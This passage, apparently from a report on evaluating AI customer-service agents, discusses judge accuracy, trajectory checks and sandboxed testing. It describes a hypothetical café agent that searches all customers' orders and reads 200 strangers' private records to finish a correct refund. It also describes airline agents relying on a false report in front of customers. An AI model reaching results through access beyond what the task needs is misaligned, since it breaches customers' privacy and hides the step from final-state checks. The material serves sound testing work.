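Even that judge would be awkward to use on ordinary traffic. It flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of good ones. If 2% of the shop's runs are faulty, then out of 10,000 runs the judge would flag about 165 of the 200 faulty ones and 1,362 good ones. Only about 11% of the flagged runs would be faulty. A person could review them, but the shop could not use the share of flagged runs as its failure rate.

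### A correct refund reached by a forbidden step

Suppose the café's agent fails to find the kettle, so it searches all customers' orders for kettles. It reads the names and addresses of 200 other customers, finds the café's order and refunds $40. The refund is right, the message is true, and the payment system contains exactly the expected change. But the agent has read private records it had no reason to see, and because reading doesn't change any data, this is visible only in the trajectory.

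Ordinary code can run simple checks on a trajectory, for example by confirming from the recorded tool calls that every order lookup used the identifier of the customer who wrote in. Forbidding particular steps, such as a refund before the agent has read the policy, is safer than requiring one exact sequence.

Checking only the last message can also miss earlier errors. In 27 airline runs, the agent relied on the false report before it saw that the booking was unchanged. It had dropped the false claim by the end of 26 of these runs. A test that checked only the end of the conversation would have passed those 26 on this point, although a customer might already have acted on the false claim.

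Developers can usually see these steps in their monitoring software, but Huo and colleagues observe that developers seldom turn what they see into automatic tests. They also observe that only about 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects concern security, performance, privacy and similar requirements.

### Tests that can do harm

A search for harmful actions will cause harm if the tools are real. When Dip and colleagues' harness sent every tool call twice as a precaution, it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average. If the shop injected timeouts into its live payment system, it would lose real money on each double refund it found. ChainFuzzer looks for requests that make an agent run dangerous commands, which is unsafe on a computer that holds anything valuable.

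The tester therefore needs an isolated environment with a copy of the payment system, invented customers, a mail server that delivers nothing, and no access to outside websites. The harness should enforce these limits and reset the copy before each run.

Isolation makes a test less realistic. Wu and colleagues note that blocked network access or missing passwords can stop a chain of tools from completing, so a real weakness may not show. A simulated tool may also lack faults that the real one has. If the developer of the shop's test environment writes an order search that returns every order, the café's failure cannot occur in any test run.

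Testers can make the copy more realistic by studying the real tools separately. Dip and colleagues queried their public databases about once per second, used no passwords and only read data. The shop could query its real order search for a customer with a long history, discover the limit of 20 and build it into the copy. Huo and colleagues recommend doing complete runs in an environment as close as possible to the real one and checking every file, record and outside call. The copy will still lack any quirk nobody thought to look for, and it goes out of date whenever a real tool changes.
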